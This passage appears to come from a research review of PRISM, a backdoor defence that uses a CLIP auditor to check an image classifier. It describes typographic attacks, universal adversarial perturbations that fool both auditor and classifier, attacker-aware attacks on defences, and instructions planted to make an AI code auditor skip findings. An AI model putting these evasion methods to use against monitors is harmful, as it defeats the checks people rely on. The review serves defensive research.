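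Getting the auditor from a different company only modestly reduces the chance that it shares the main model's errors. On the Hugging Face data, when both models in a pair were wrong, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. Models of average accuracy with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Accuracy also affected agreement, as Goel and colleagues found too, and pairs of strong models agreed most. The developer's name can also be a poor guide to whether two models are independent. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

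Adding more auditors also helps less than their number suggests. If three auditors each accept 1% of bad answers, all three will accept one bad answer in a million if their errors are independent, but one in a hundred if their errors overlap completely. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models judging text carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

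### Evidence from vision models

These results are about language models answering questions or judging text, whereas PRISM pairs an image classifier with CLIP. The older research on image classifiers began with equally discouraging results. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures whose texture came from a different object. Different networks' mistakes overlapped more than different people's did, whatever the networks' architecture. The networks' overlap with human mistakes was close to zero in two of the three experiments. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that mistakes overlapped as much between networks trained without labels and ordinary classifiers as within each group.

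Training two models on different data seems to make their errors differ more than giving them different architectures does. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), one copy of a network was trained on ImageNet and another on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. Their errors overlapped less than those of two different networks trained on the same data. This is probably because a dataset contains shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with one class, and any sufficiently flexible network will learn them.

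*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) is the best evidence in PRISM's favour. It compared 82 image models with ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. For most of the work it used only models of similar accuracy, so that differences in skill would not distort the results. Errors overlapped least when the other model had learned from a different, much larger dataset, as CLIP and Google's similar model ALIGN had. ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of ImageNet images correctly and ALIGN 75.5%, while a combination of the two reached 83.4%. CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. PRISM uses nearly the same pairing, and these results agree with the gain in clean accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

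That advantage shrinks when the audited model is itself a vision-language model. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 generative vision-language models from eight families on questions about pictures. Correctness on a question had a correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. Some of this correlation must come from questions that are hard for every model. Still, the 17 models were equivalent to only about 2.9 independent voters on the main test, and on 2.5% of the questions the majority was wrong although the best model was right. A defender who uses one such model to check another should expect them to share many mistakes.

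It is less clear that vision models grow more alike as they improve. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 public models on chest X-rays and found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and its agreement with the others. Three models built for medical images were among the four most accurate and also among the four least similar to the rest. However, the paper compared how the models arrange images internally, not which mistakes they make. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) compared mistakes and found that image generators used as classifiers make different errors from ordinary classifiers, and that their errors are more like people's. An auditor of that type might add more independence than CLIP does, though the comparison involved no attacks.

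These studies examined natural mistakes, and none measured the share of successful attacks that an auditor accepts. Two models can make many of the same natural mistakes and still react differently to an attack such as a yellow square. The results apply most directly to the audited model's ordinary errors, which an auditor with similar training will often miss.

### Does the auditor use the picture?

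A generative auditor can fail more simply, by answering without much regard to the image. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. Across six vision-language models and three tests, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the samples. Blurring the whole picture almost always had an effect, so the models used the image but often made no use of the detail in question.

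The output of the models' image encoders usually reflected the blur, but the models' answers rarely changed. On 83 samples where the models reacted little to the blur, a simple classifier reading each encoder's output could tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, while the model's first choice of word changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. The models also tended to ignore the picture on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models. Two generative models may therefore share this weakness even when they come from different families.

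A model can show no reaction and still be correct. On a test of whether objects are present, one model had an error rate of 10.5% on the fifth of samples with the weakest reaction and zero on the fifth with the strongest. On a test of finer visual details, the error rate was 15% for the weakest fifth and 25% for the strongest. CLIP may avoid the problem that Zhang describes, because it compares the image encoder's output directly with the class names, without a language model in between. However, its image encoder can still respond to the wrong feature.

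The way the defender puts the question also matters. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked vision-language models to choose the better of two answers to a question about a picture, with and without the picture. No model's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points or more when the picture was removed. On one benchmark, GPT-4o went from 66.5% to 65.5%, and two of the six models did slightly better without the picture. The models tended to choose the more informative answer even when it contradicted the picture. In one example, a model preferred an answer that invented a name for a park, but when asked directly, it correctly replied that the picture did not show the name.

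PRISM's design avoids this bias. Its auditor scores the class names from the image alone and never sees the audited model's answer, and a bare class name is too short to include persuasive detail. An auditor that reads a chatbot's full reply about an image has neither protection. Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version. Anyone about to install a generative auditor could easily run the same test, with and without the image. If the verdicts barely change, the auditor is not judging by what the picture shows.

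## Words in the picture: typographic attacks on the auditor

An auditor that passes that test can still be misled by words in the picture. In a typographic attack, someone puts words in an image so that a model answers based on the words instead of the object. A person can easily recognize a frog with "plane" written in the corner of the image, but CLIP may call it an airplane. The attacker only needs a way to get the word into the picture, and doesn't need computation or access to training data.

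Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI first described the effect in 2021 in *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, a study of CLIP's inner workings. When they stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP identified the object as whatever was written on the label. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025), Goh's team suggested that this happened because some units in the network respond to a concept in any form, including its written name.

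### Why the written word can outweigh the object

CLIP's training rewards reading text in images, because many web images contain words that their captions repeat, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop sign. Wang and colleagues cite a count in which half the images in LAION-2B, the dataset used to train PRISM's usual auditor, contained text. A model trained this way treats the letters "plane" in an image as good evidence that the caption mentions a plane, whatever else the picture shows.

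Training data strongly affects how often misleading text causes a model to misidentify an object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same design on photographs of objects with a misleading note beside them. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection chose the object 88.7% of the time. A model trained only on the image-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP rated a good match chose it 71.2% of the time. CLIP probably gives high ratings to captions that repeat the text in the image, so a model trained on the filtered pairs also learns to rely on that text.

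A few components inside the network produce most of the effect. CLIP's usual image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In each layer, several attention heads add information from the patches to one extra list, the class token, which becomes the image's embedding at the end. Each head sets how much the class token takes from each patch.

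In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced a written word through these layers. They wrote a wrong class name on each of many ImageNet photographs, then trained two simple classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to name the object and one to name the written word. The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer. The word classifier did poorly in the early layers, improved rather suddenly in the second half of the network, and was more than 99% accurate by the last layer.

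To find the heads responsible, they added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated for each head

text share = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches.

A few heads had a share more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. A high share doesn't prove that a head causes the mistake, so Hufe and colleagues adjusted these heads. The model named the object more often when they made the class token take less from the patches through these heads, and the attack grew stronger when they made it take more. One such head also reacted to some ImageNet photographs that were supposed to be text-free but contained watermarks and copyright lines.

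### PRISM under a typographic attack

Xu and colleagues ran a typographic attack against their own auditor. They wrote "Plane" in bright red in the bottom-left corner of CIFAR-10 images, with "airplane" as the target class. The letters were about 7 pixels tall in a 32-pixel-high image and left most of the object visible. Xu and colleagues call the word a trigger that activates the audited model, so the model had presumably learned to answer "airplane" whenever the word appeared.

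The word in the image raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 60.1% for CLIP used alone, and from 1.3% to 15.6% for PRISM. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the auditor's weights did not protect it, because the attack comes in through the image.

They credit the prototypes for the difference between 60.1% and 15.6%. Writing "Plane" on a picture moves its embedding towards the text anchor for "airplane", which comes from words. The prototype comes from accepted images, and few real photographs of airplanes have "Plane" written on them in red. A picture of a frog labeled "Plane" therefore resembles the prototype less than it resembles the text anchor.

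PRISM's decision rule supports this explanation. When the audited model and the auditor both choose the target class, PRISM returns it regardless of the threshold. If PRISM had used only text anchors, and the word had always made the audited model choose the target class, at least 60.1% of the attacks would have succeeded. The prototypes must have prevented most of those. Xu and colleagues tested PRISM without prototypes only against ordinary backdoors, not against this attack.

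The prototypes cannot remove the problem, because PRISM computes both scores from the same image embedding. When the word shifts that embedding towards "airplane", it will often bring it closer to the airplane prototype too. In the earlier invented example, PRISM rejected the label "airplane" for a triggered frog. Suppose the word changes the frog's scores as follows.

| Class | Text score | Prototype score | Fused score |
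|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Frog | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

On the text scores alone, "airplane" would lead by 0.10. The prototypes favour "frog" but only cut the lead to 0.01. The margin is Δ = exp(0.29 − 0.28) = 1.010, which is above the threshold of 0.992, so PRISM accepts "airplane". A stricter threshold of 1.02 would not change the result to "frog", because the auditor's own answer is also "airplane".

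Small differences in the prototype score decide which labeled images get past PRISM. If the score for "airplane" were 0.20 instead of 0.24, the fused score would be 0.27 and the margin 0.990, and PRISM would reject the label and return "frog".

### One word on one dataset

The 15.6% figure comes from a single word, in one colour and position, with one target class on one dataset. Xu and colleagues did not search for a more effective version, and the word they used was not the exact class name, "airplane".

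Other words could give very different results. Wang and colleagues attacked the same type of CLIP that PRISM uses, with 579 one-word class names from ImageNet. They wrote each word eight times across 30,940 images that the model had classified correctly. The model assigned fewer than 5% of the images to the class named by some words, and more than 20% for others.

Attacks also succeeded more often when CLIP already placed the original image close to the word, as with "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, on a picture of a dragonfly. Choosing words by this closeness improved the success rate by 21% over choosing them at random. An attacker with a fixed target class has less choice of words but can still choose the images. "Plane" would probably work better on birds than on frogs, and an average over nine classes doesn't show such differences.

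These results suggest that 15.6% is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. They do not show how much worse PRISM would do, because Wang and colleagues tested CLIP without prototypes.

### How vulnerable current models are

Westerhoff and colleagues built the largest collection of real typographic attacks. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The 1,162 images cover 660 objects and 206 words, some of them relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Each photograph has two edited versions, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the same word in a computer font. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of the word from that of the note, the lighting and everything else in the scene.

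The model has to choose between two labels, the object and the written word. Across 99 embedding models such as CLIP, accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points when the word was handwritten and 36 when it was printed. The two-way choice makes the test somewhat artificial, because in practice the model might choose a third label.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
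|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-32, LAION-2B (PRISM's auditor) | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Xu and colleagues happened to choose one of the more robust versions of CLIP. Replacing it with OpenAI's original would make the auditor much more vulnerable to this attack. A larger CLIP would not necessarily help, because Westerhoff and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness among the embedding models. Larger notes were more effective, and models that cut the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable.

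Size did help the generative models. Both LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI image encoder, which on its own scored only 33.9% with handwritten words, so the larger language model evidently made better use of the encoder's output. But larger models don't always score higher. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested open models released in 2025 on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.1% correctly, InternVL3.5-8B 58.2% and Gemma 3 12B 48.2%. These questions are harder than choosing between two labels, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table, but they suggest that models newer than CLIP still have the problem. The strongest models of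 late 2026 may well do better than GPT-4o did, but a defender who wants a fast, cheap auditor is more likely to use something like CLIP.

### A second model that misleads a robot

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) traced how a typographic mistake leads to a physical action by a simulated household robot. The robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, so that the robot would normally see the sticker before the object.

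The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In 37 of those, it took the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because CLIP reacted to the writing in the background. In the 19 failed attacks, the sticker never scored high enough, usually because the robot saw it from a bad angle or something blocked the view.

Iranmanesh and Liu selected the 59 trials from a set of 1,199, keeping only those in which the robot, without a sticker, either completed the task or failed at the last step, putting the object down. This makes it easier to attribute a wrong pick to the sticker, but it leaves out most of the situations a robot would face. They also placed the stickers where they would be easy to see.

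A more serious reservation is that Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot themselves, and its original object detector does not react to written words in this way. CLIP compared each detected object with the name of the object the robot was looking for, and overruled the detector if the similarity exceeded 0.28. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often existing household robots would fail.

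This example is more informative about auditors. CLIP could overrule another model, as an auditor can, although it was looking for a target rather than checking a finished answer. The system failed because CLIP was vulnerable to the sticker, even though the detector was not. This is the case described earlier, in which an attack fools only the auditor and the second opinion causes the error.

Adjusting the threshold would not have helped this system either. The real object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The stickers that worked scored in the same range as the real object, so any threshold that accepted the real object would also have accepted them. The robot then stored the wrong label in its map of the room and later acted on it without looking again. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest confirming a label from several viewpoints before storing it, and running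 the classifier again just before the robot grasps anything.

### Defences and what they cost

A few attention heads carry the information about written text, so one defence is to switch them off. Hufe and colleagues test the heads in order of text share, highest first, and switch off each one whose removal improves accuracy on images with misleading text. They stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the smallest CLIP they tested, this switched off 8 of 144 heads. The procedure requires labeled images but no retraining, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

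The method also worked on a specialist model, which matters to a defender who needs an auditor with medical knowledge. Hufe and colleagues wrote misleading labels on pictures of skin lesions and gave the pictures to a version of CLIP built for dermatology. On one melanoma dataset, the labels reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

Liu and colleagues find the heads faster and without labels. Their method draws random directions in the space of each head's output, on the theory that some of them will happen to line up with a concept such as "written text". For each direction it calculates how much each patch contributes:

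contribution = attention to the patch × (patch's value in that direction − head's overall output in that direction).

A patch contributes a lot if the head attends to it and the patch contains more of the concept than the head's overall output. The researchers add text to 1,280 images at known positions and average the positive contributions inside and outside the text. If a head's contributions come from the text unusually often compared with other heads in its layer, they switch that head off for classification. The search takes less than a minute on one data-centre chip.

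Another approach, Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains an artificial word to put before each class name. The added word makes the class name's embedding less sensitive to writing in the picture. Training it requires labeled examples of attacked images. In PRISM it would change only the text anchors, so writing in the picture would still affect the prototype scores.

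The table gives average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. The first results column covers 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, and the second covers ImageNet pictures in which an image generator has placed a wrong class name. All the figures come from Liu and colleagues except the 81.2%, which comes from Hufe and colleagues' results.

| Defence | Handwritten notes | Generated text | Ordinary images |
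|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Training-free localisation | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Dyslexify, because Liu and colleagues gave it the same small share of ImageNet that their own method uses. With its usual amount of data, Dyslexify reached 68.5% on the handwritten notes. The ranking also varies between datasets. In tests by Hufe and colleagues, Defense-Prefix beat Dyslexify by 82.8% to 60.6% on one set of handwritten notes and lost to it on two others.

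For an auditor, the share of images that the model labels with the written word matters more than accuracy, because the attack succeeds on those images. The method of Liu and colleagues reduced this share from 38.0% to 17.4% on the handwritten notes. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can try several images would still get through fairly soon.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, intervene at a finer level than attention heads. They train an extra network to split CLIP's internal activity into thousands of separate features, then suppress the ones that respond to text. This worked best in the middle layers. The defence takes more work than switching off a few heads because the extra network has to be trained.

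A much simpler method may work best for pictures of objects. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image, blurred any text it found and passed the result to an unmodified CLIP. On ImageNet photographs with printed labels, average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 76.8%, compared with 72.4% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. But the detector has to run on every image, and it might miss handwriting or letters 7 pixels high, which this comparison did not include.

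None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test is not feasible, because an attacker cannot calculate a better word the way they can calculate a better change to pixels. This argument is unconvincing, because Wang and colleagues improved their attack just by choosing better words, and an attacker could do the same against a defended model.

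Switching off heads also protects generative auditors much less. These models usually take in the image patches as well as, or instead of, the class token, so text in the image can still affect the answer through the patches. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to seven generative models, each model's average accuracy under attack improved by less than 2 percentage points, and the two InternVL models barely improved.

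### What an auditor loses when it cannot read

Hufe and colleagues call their modified models "dyslexic", and the models do lose substantial reading ability. They asked CLIP to match pictures of single words with the right entry in a list. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the list. The smallest model fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on the short lists.

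An auditor's inability to read text would hardly matter on CIFAR-10, where telling a frog from an airplane takes no reading, but it would matter for traffic signs. Two speed-limit signs can differ only in the number printed on them, and an auditor that cannot read the number cannot tell whether the classifier got it right. Reading also matters for medicine bottles, food packages, and offensive images whose meaning depends on a caption. Blurring all text would cause the same problem or a worse one. Wang and colleagues point out that a system also cannot simply refuse every image with text in it, because too many legitimate images contain some.

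A defender can avoid the choice by letting the auditor read text but trusting its verdict less when text is present. Iranmanesh and Liu propose something like this for robots, though they did not test it. A text detector would flag any view that contains prominent printed words, and the system would require a second check before relying on the label. One possible check is to run the auditor again with the text blurred. If the auditor labeled a frog an airplane only because of the red letters, the two verdicts will differ. They will also differ on a speed-limit sign, so the system must account for classes in which the writing is part of the object.

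Repetition may also expose an attacker. Someone who always wants the answer "airplane" will tend to write similar words on many unrelated pictures, and a monitor that compares recent images could detect this. Wang and colleagues show that an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can avoid repetition by using each word only once.

### Words that act as instructions

In all the attacks described so far, the written word works as a label. CLIP only measures how well a picture matches a sentence, so it cannot follow instructions. Writing "approve this image" on a picture of a frog would move the picture's embedding somewhat towards those of signs and documents, and probably not towards "airplane".

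A generative auditor can treat writing in a picture as an instruction. It receives the image together with the defender's question, and text in the image may influence its answer. The writing therefore doesn't have to name the target class. An auditor that reads another model's reply is vulnerable in the same way, since an attacker who can influence the reply can place instructions in it.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, address this problem in a different kind of auditor, a language model that searches software for security flaws. The software may contain text instructing the auditor to ignore its orders, leave out a finding or declare the inspection complete. Yang and colleagues instruct the auditor to treat everything it inspects as data and never to obey it. The surrounding program also keeps inspected material separate from instructions, so that nothing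 in a file can by itself add a task or end the inspection.

They do not report how often either layer stops an attack, and their auditor reads code and the output of software tools, not photographs. But the second layer seems sounder because it does not depend on the model following instructions. PRISM has some of this protection by design. Even when its auditor is a generative model, PRISM takes only the probabilities of the class names from it and applies the threshold in ordinary code. An instruction in the picture could distort those probabilities, but it could not make PRISM skip the check or change the rule. An attacker has more ways to manipulate a system that acts on an auditor's free-form verdict.

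Telling a generative auditor to ignore instructions in the picture does not protect it from misleading written labels, because it may follow none of those instructions and still treat the word "plane" as evidence that the picture shows a plane.

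## Small pixel changes that mislead both models

An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image's pixels. It is often invisible and contains no text, unlike the word "Plane" on a picture of a frog, which a person can see and a text detector can find. Choosing a clean auditor does not solve the problem, because the same perturbation can push both the auditor and the audited model towards the same wrong answer.

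### How small changes add up

Every pixel value in an image affects the image's CLIP embedding. A slight change to one value hardly moves the embedding, but slight changes to thousands of values can move it a long way if they all push it in the same direction.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. In the earlier invented example, the auditor scored a frog at 0.30 for "frog" and 0.18 for "airplane". Suppose that taking a typical colour value from its minimum to its maximum would change the gap between these scores by only 0.0015. A bound of ε = 8/255 lets each value move by about 0.031 of its range. If every value moves in the direction that favours "airplane", the gap changes by

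3,072 × 0.0015 × 0.031 ≈ 0.14.

This is more than the original gap of 0.12, so "airplane" now leads. Random noise of the same strength would change the gap by only about 0.003, because most of its effects cancel out. Effects don't add up this neatly in real networks, but the example shows why thousands of tiny, deliberately chosen changes can change a model's answer when random noise of the same strength can't.

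The attacker has to know which way to move each pixel value. The gradient shows this by listing how much a score rises or falls as each value changes. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate it quickly. Without the weights, an attacker has to estimate it from the model's answers, and a service can limit the number of queries. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) say in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* that forcing a chosen answer usually takes 5,000 to 50,000 queries if the service returns only labels.

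PRISM's auditor is a public model, so an attacker can study it without querying it. Its public weights let outsiders inspect it for backdoors, but they also let any attacker compute its gradients.

### One pattern against 85 classifiers

Xu, Dai and colleagues used those gradients in an attack called UnivIntruder. All four of them also worked on PRISM. The attack looks for a single pattern T that works on as many images as possible, which researchers call a universal perturbation. Its objective is to minimise

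the average of L(f(x + T), target class) over images x,

while no value in T exceeds ε in size. Here f is the classifier under attack, and L is a loss that is low when f gives the target class.

The attacker in this study has neither the classifier f nor its training data, and uses a public CLIP model instead. The attacker knows the class names and the image size, and has a public collection of other images. The pattern shifts CLIP's embedding of an image towards the target class, and the attacker hopes it will affect separately trained classifiers in the same way.

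Xu, Dai and colleagues tested this on 85 classifiers of many designs.

| Dataset | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Caltech-101 (photographs in 101 classes) | 85.8% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet | 67.1% | 85.1% |

ImageNet is harder partly because many of its 1,000 classes resemble one another. The target class there was "hen", and some classifiers predicted a similar bird instead. "Hen" was among the classifier's top five predictions for 95.4% of the images.

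These results use a bound of 32/255, four times the 8/255 common in research on perturbations. At this strength, ten volunteers with expertise in the field judged about a third of the images abnormal, but their accuracy at naming the objects fell by less than 10%. At 16/255, they rated nearly all the images normal, but the attack was weaker, with an ASR of 71.1% on CIFAR-10.

### What this means for PRISM

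UnivIntruder used a version of CLIP called ViT-B-32, trained on LAION-2B. PRISM's usual auditor has the same design and training data. An attacker who computes a pattern on that auditor may therefore also fool the audited model, even with no access to that model and no backdoor in either one.

PRISM would probably fail here, but this is an inference, because Xu and colleagues report no test of it against computed perturbations. The inference rests on PRISM's rule of returning any answer on which both models agree. If a pattern fools the classifier on 96.5% of images, PRISM's protection depends almost entirely on the auditor, and the attacker computed the pattern to mislead the auditor.

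The prototypes would probably help less against a computed pattern than they did against the word "Plane". A written word mainly moves the image's embedding towards the text anchor, but an attacker can compute a pattern to move it towards any chosen embedding. Xu, Dai and colleagues also aimed UnivIntruder at the embeddings of example images instead of class names. On a face-recognition task, where CLIP had too little information about the people's names, four photographs per person were enough for an ASR above 90%. An attacker with a few photographs of airplanes could therefore aim at something close to PRISM's airplane prototype.

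The size of the effect is unknown. The success rates above are for ordinary classifiers, and shifting CLIP's embedding towards a class does not always make that class CLIP's top prediction. PRISM's prototypes also depend on images that the attacker may not have seen.

### An attack on both models at once

Multi-Shield, the 2024 defence that abstains when CLIP and the classifier disagree, provides more direct evidence. Villani and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of both models and of the rule. The attack then had to lower the score of the true class while meeting two conditions:

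distance from the original image ≤ ε, and rejection score ≤ 0.

The rejection score is zero only when the two models agree, so the attacker has to make both choose the same wrong class.

With a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and a bound of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 79.6% of images. Multi-Shield abstained on only 0.4%, compared with 91.8% when the attack did not target CLIP. Attacks on CLIP alone succeeded on every image, so having to fool both models lowered the success rate by only about a fifth. PRISM would probably have let most of these errors through too, because the two models agreed.

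The results varied widely on four other datasets. The table shows the share of attacked images on which Multi-Shield either abstained or answered correctly. All three classifiers scored close to zero without Multi-Shield.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (dishes) | 74.4% | 65.4% | 27.9% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 71.3% | 67.3% | 39.2% |
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 61.2% | 51.5% | 17.2% |
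| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 28.4% | 22.2% | 18.4% |

On every dataset, the attack worked best when the classifier was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The CLIP models that Villani and colleagues describe have image encoders of the same general design, which may make it easier to find one change that fools both. If so, a defender would do better to pair CLIP with a classifier of another type, such as ResNet. The higher numbers may also overstate how well the defence works, since a poor search can miss a perturbation that would have succeeded.

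An outside auditor still did better than a detector based on the classifier's own internal features. Deep Neural Rejection, a detector of that kind, protected the standard CIFAR-10 classifier on 96.1% of images when the attacker ignored the detector, but on none when the attacker took it into account. Multi-Shield still protected the classifier on 20.2% of images when the attacker took Multi-Shield into account.

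Multi-Shield and UnivIntruder each provide part of the evidence against PRISM. The attack on Multi-Shield fooled both models with pixel changes of 8/255, but the attacker had the weights of both. UnivIntruder needed only CLIP, but it used larger changes, and its published success rates were measured without an auditor. The missing experiment is to compute a pattern using CLIP alone and then test it on a complete system of classifier and auditor.

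### Where transfer weakens

Many perturbations work only on the model they were computed on, because they exploit quirks that other models lack. Xu, Dai and colleagues compared UnivIntruder with three strong earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The earlier attacks had average attack success rates of 41% to 67% when the attacker computed the perturbations on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but only 9% to 28% when the attacker used CLIP instead. UnivIntruder reached 69.7% with CLIP, averaged over families of classifiers.

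UnivIntruder avoids much of this problem by searching for a pattern that still works after small random changes to the image, such as a slight rotation. Without this requirement, its ASR fell to between 0.4% and 11.5% on the four ImageNet classifiers in that test. A CLIP-based auditor is therefore fairly safe from an attacker who just runs a standard method on it and hopes the result will also fool the classifier.

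Even UnivIntruder has clear limits:

- At 16/255, its average ASR on ImageNet was 30.4%, and below 15% for both families of transformer.
- With "Labrador retriever" as the target instead of "hen", the average at the full bound was 23.0%.
- With "road" as the target on CIFAR-100, it fooled the ResNets only 14.6% of the time, but the vision transformers 93.1% of the time.

An attacker who can query the audited model can partly make up for weak transfer. Xu, Dai and colleagues used their pattern as the starting point for a query attack on a ResNet-50, with a bound of 16/255. This cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries, so few that a query limit would hardly stop them.

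Choosing a less common auditor may help, but attackers can also get useful gradients from other public models. UnivIntruder's average attack success rate on ImageNet was 65.0% when it used ImageBind to compute the pixel changes and 51.5% when it used SigLIP. Keeping the class list vague barely helps. Renaming classes, such as "airplane" to "jet-powered aircraft", reduced the success rate by at most five percentage points. Adding 1,000 irrelevant names to the published list sometimes made the attack stronger.

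Generative models are vulnerable too. Xu, Dai and colleagues added the "hen" pattern to ImageNet photographs at 16/255 and asked three commercial models from 2023 and 2024 what the pictures showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned only the hen for 52% of the images, GPT-4 for 34% and GPT-4o for 16%. The paper's headline rates of 80%, 64% and 54% also include answers that named both the hen and the real object.

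GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer in 24% of cases. A system could treat this description as a warning, but PRISM would discard it because PRISM takes only class scores from a generative auditor. Today's models may respond differently.

A generative model's accuracy on normal images is also a poor guide to how well it resists perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open models as they answered questions about images. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on normal images, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially when the attacks were stronger. The researchers tried only to make the answers wrong, so their results don't show how often an attacker could get a particular answer.

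### Looking for signs of a perturbation

A defender can also use a vision-language model to detect perturbed images without checking whether a particular label is right. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. A perturbation that makes CLIP mistake a frog for an airplane may also change the image's similarity to many unrelated prompts.

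The detector summarises these similarities in 43 numbers, which describe:

- how strongly the image matches each category;
- whether prompts with related meanings get similar scores;
- how far the scores are from those of clean images;
- how much they change after a small shift, a mild blur or a change in contrast.

A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into one score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it on clean and attacked images and leave the vision-language model unchanged.

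The detector's ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, was 91% to almost 100% on types of attack it had seen in training and 90% to 99.8% on types it had not. Guessing gives 50%. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked images while raising false alarms on 5% of clean ones.

The detector did much worse when the attacker took it into account. Its average ROC-AUC over three types of attack fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. The best of four other detectors, which measure how unusual an image's embedding is, reached 69.3% and 75.2% in the same test.

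With an ROC-AUC of 79.3%, the detector would catch only about 31% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width. For STL-10, the figure would be about 40%. The assumption seems reasonable because the same calculation gives 93% for the experiment in which the detector caught 92.9%. A detector this weak could add to other evidence, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone against an informed attacker.

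UnivIntruder may be especially hard for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector to detect. Measurements of stability under small changes improved the detector more than any other group, but UnivIntruder's patterns are designed to survive such changes. When Xu, Dai and colleagues measured how far embeddings moved after blurring, compression and four other alterations, the results for clean and perturbed images overlapped heavily. The detector's other measurements might still reveal the pattern, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test the detector on UnivIntruder.

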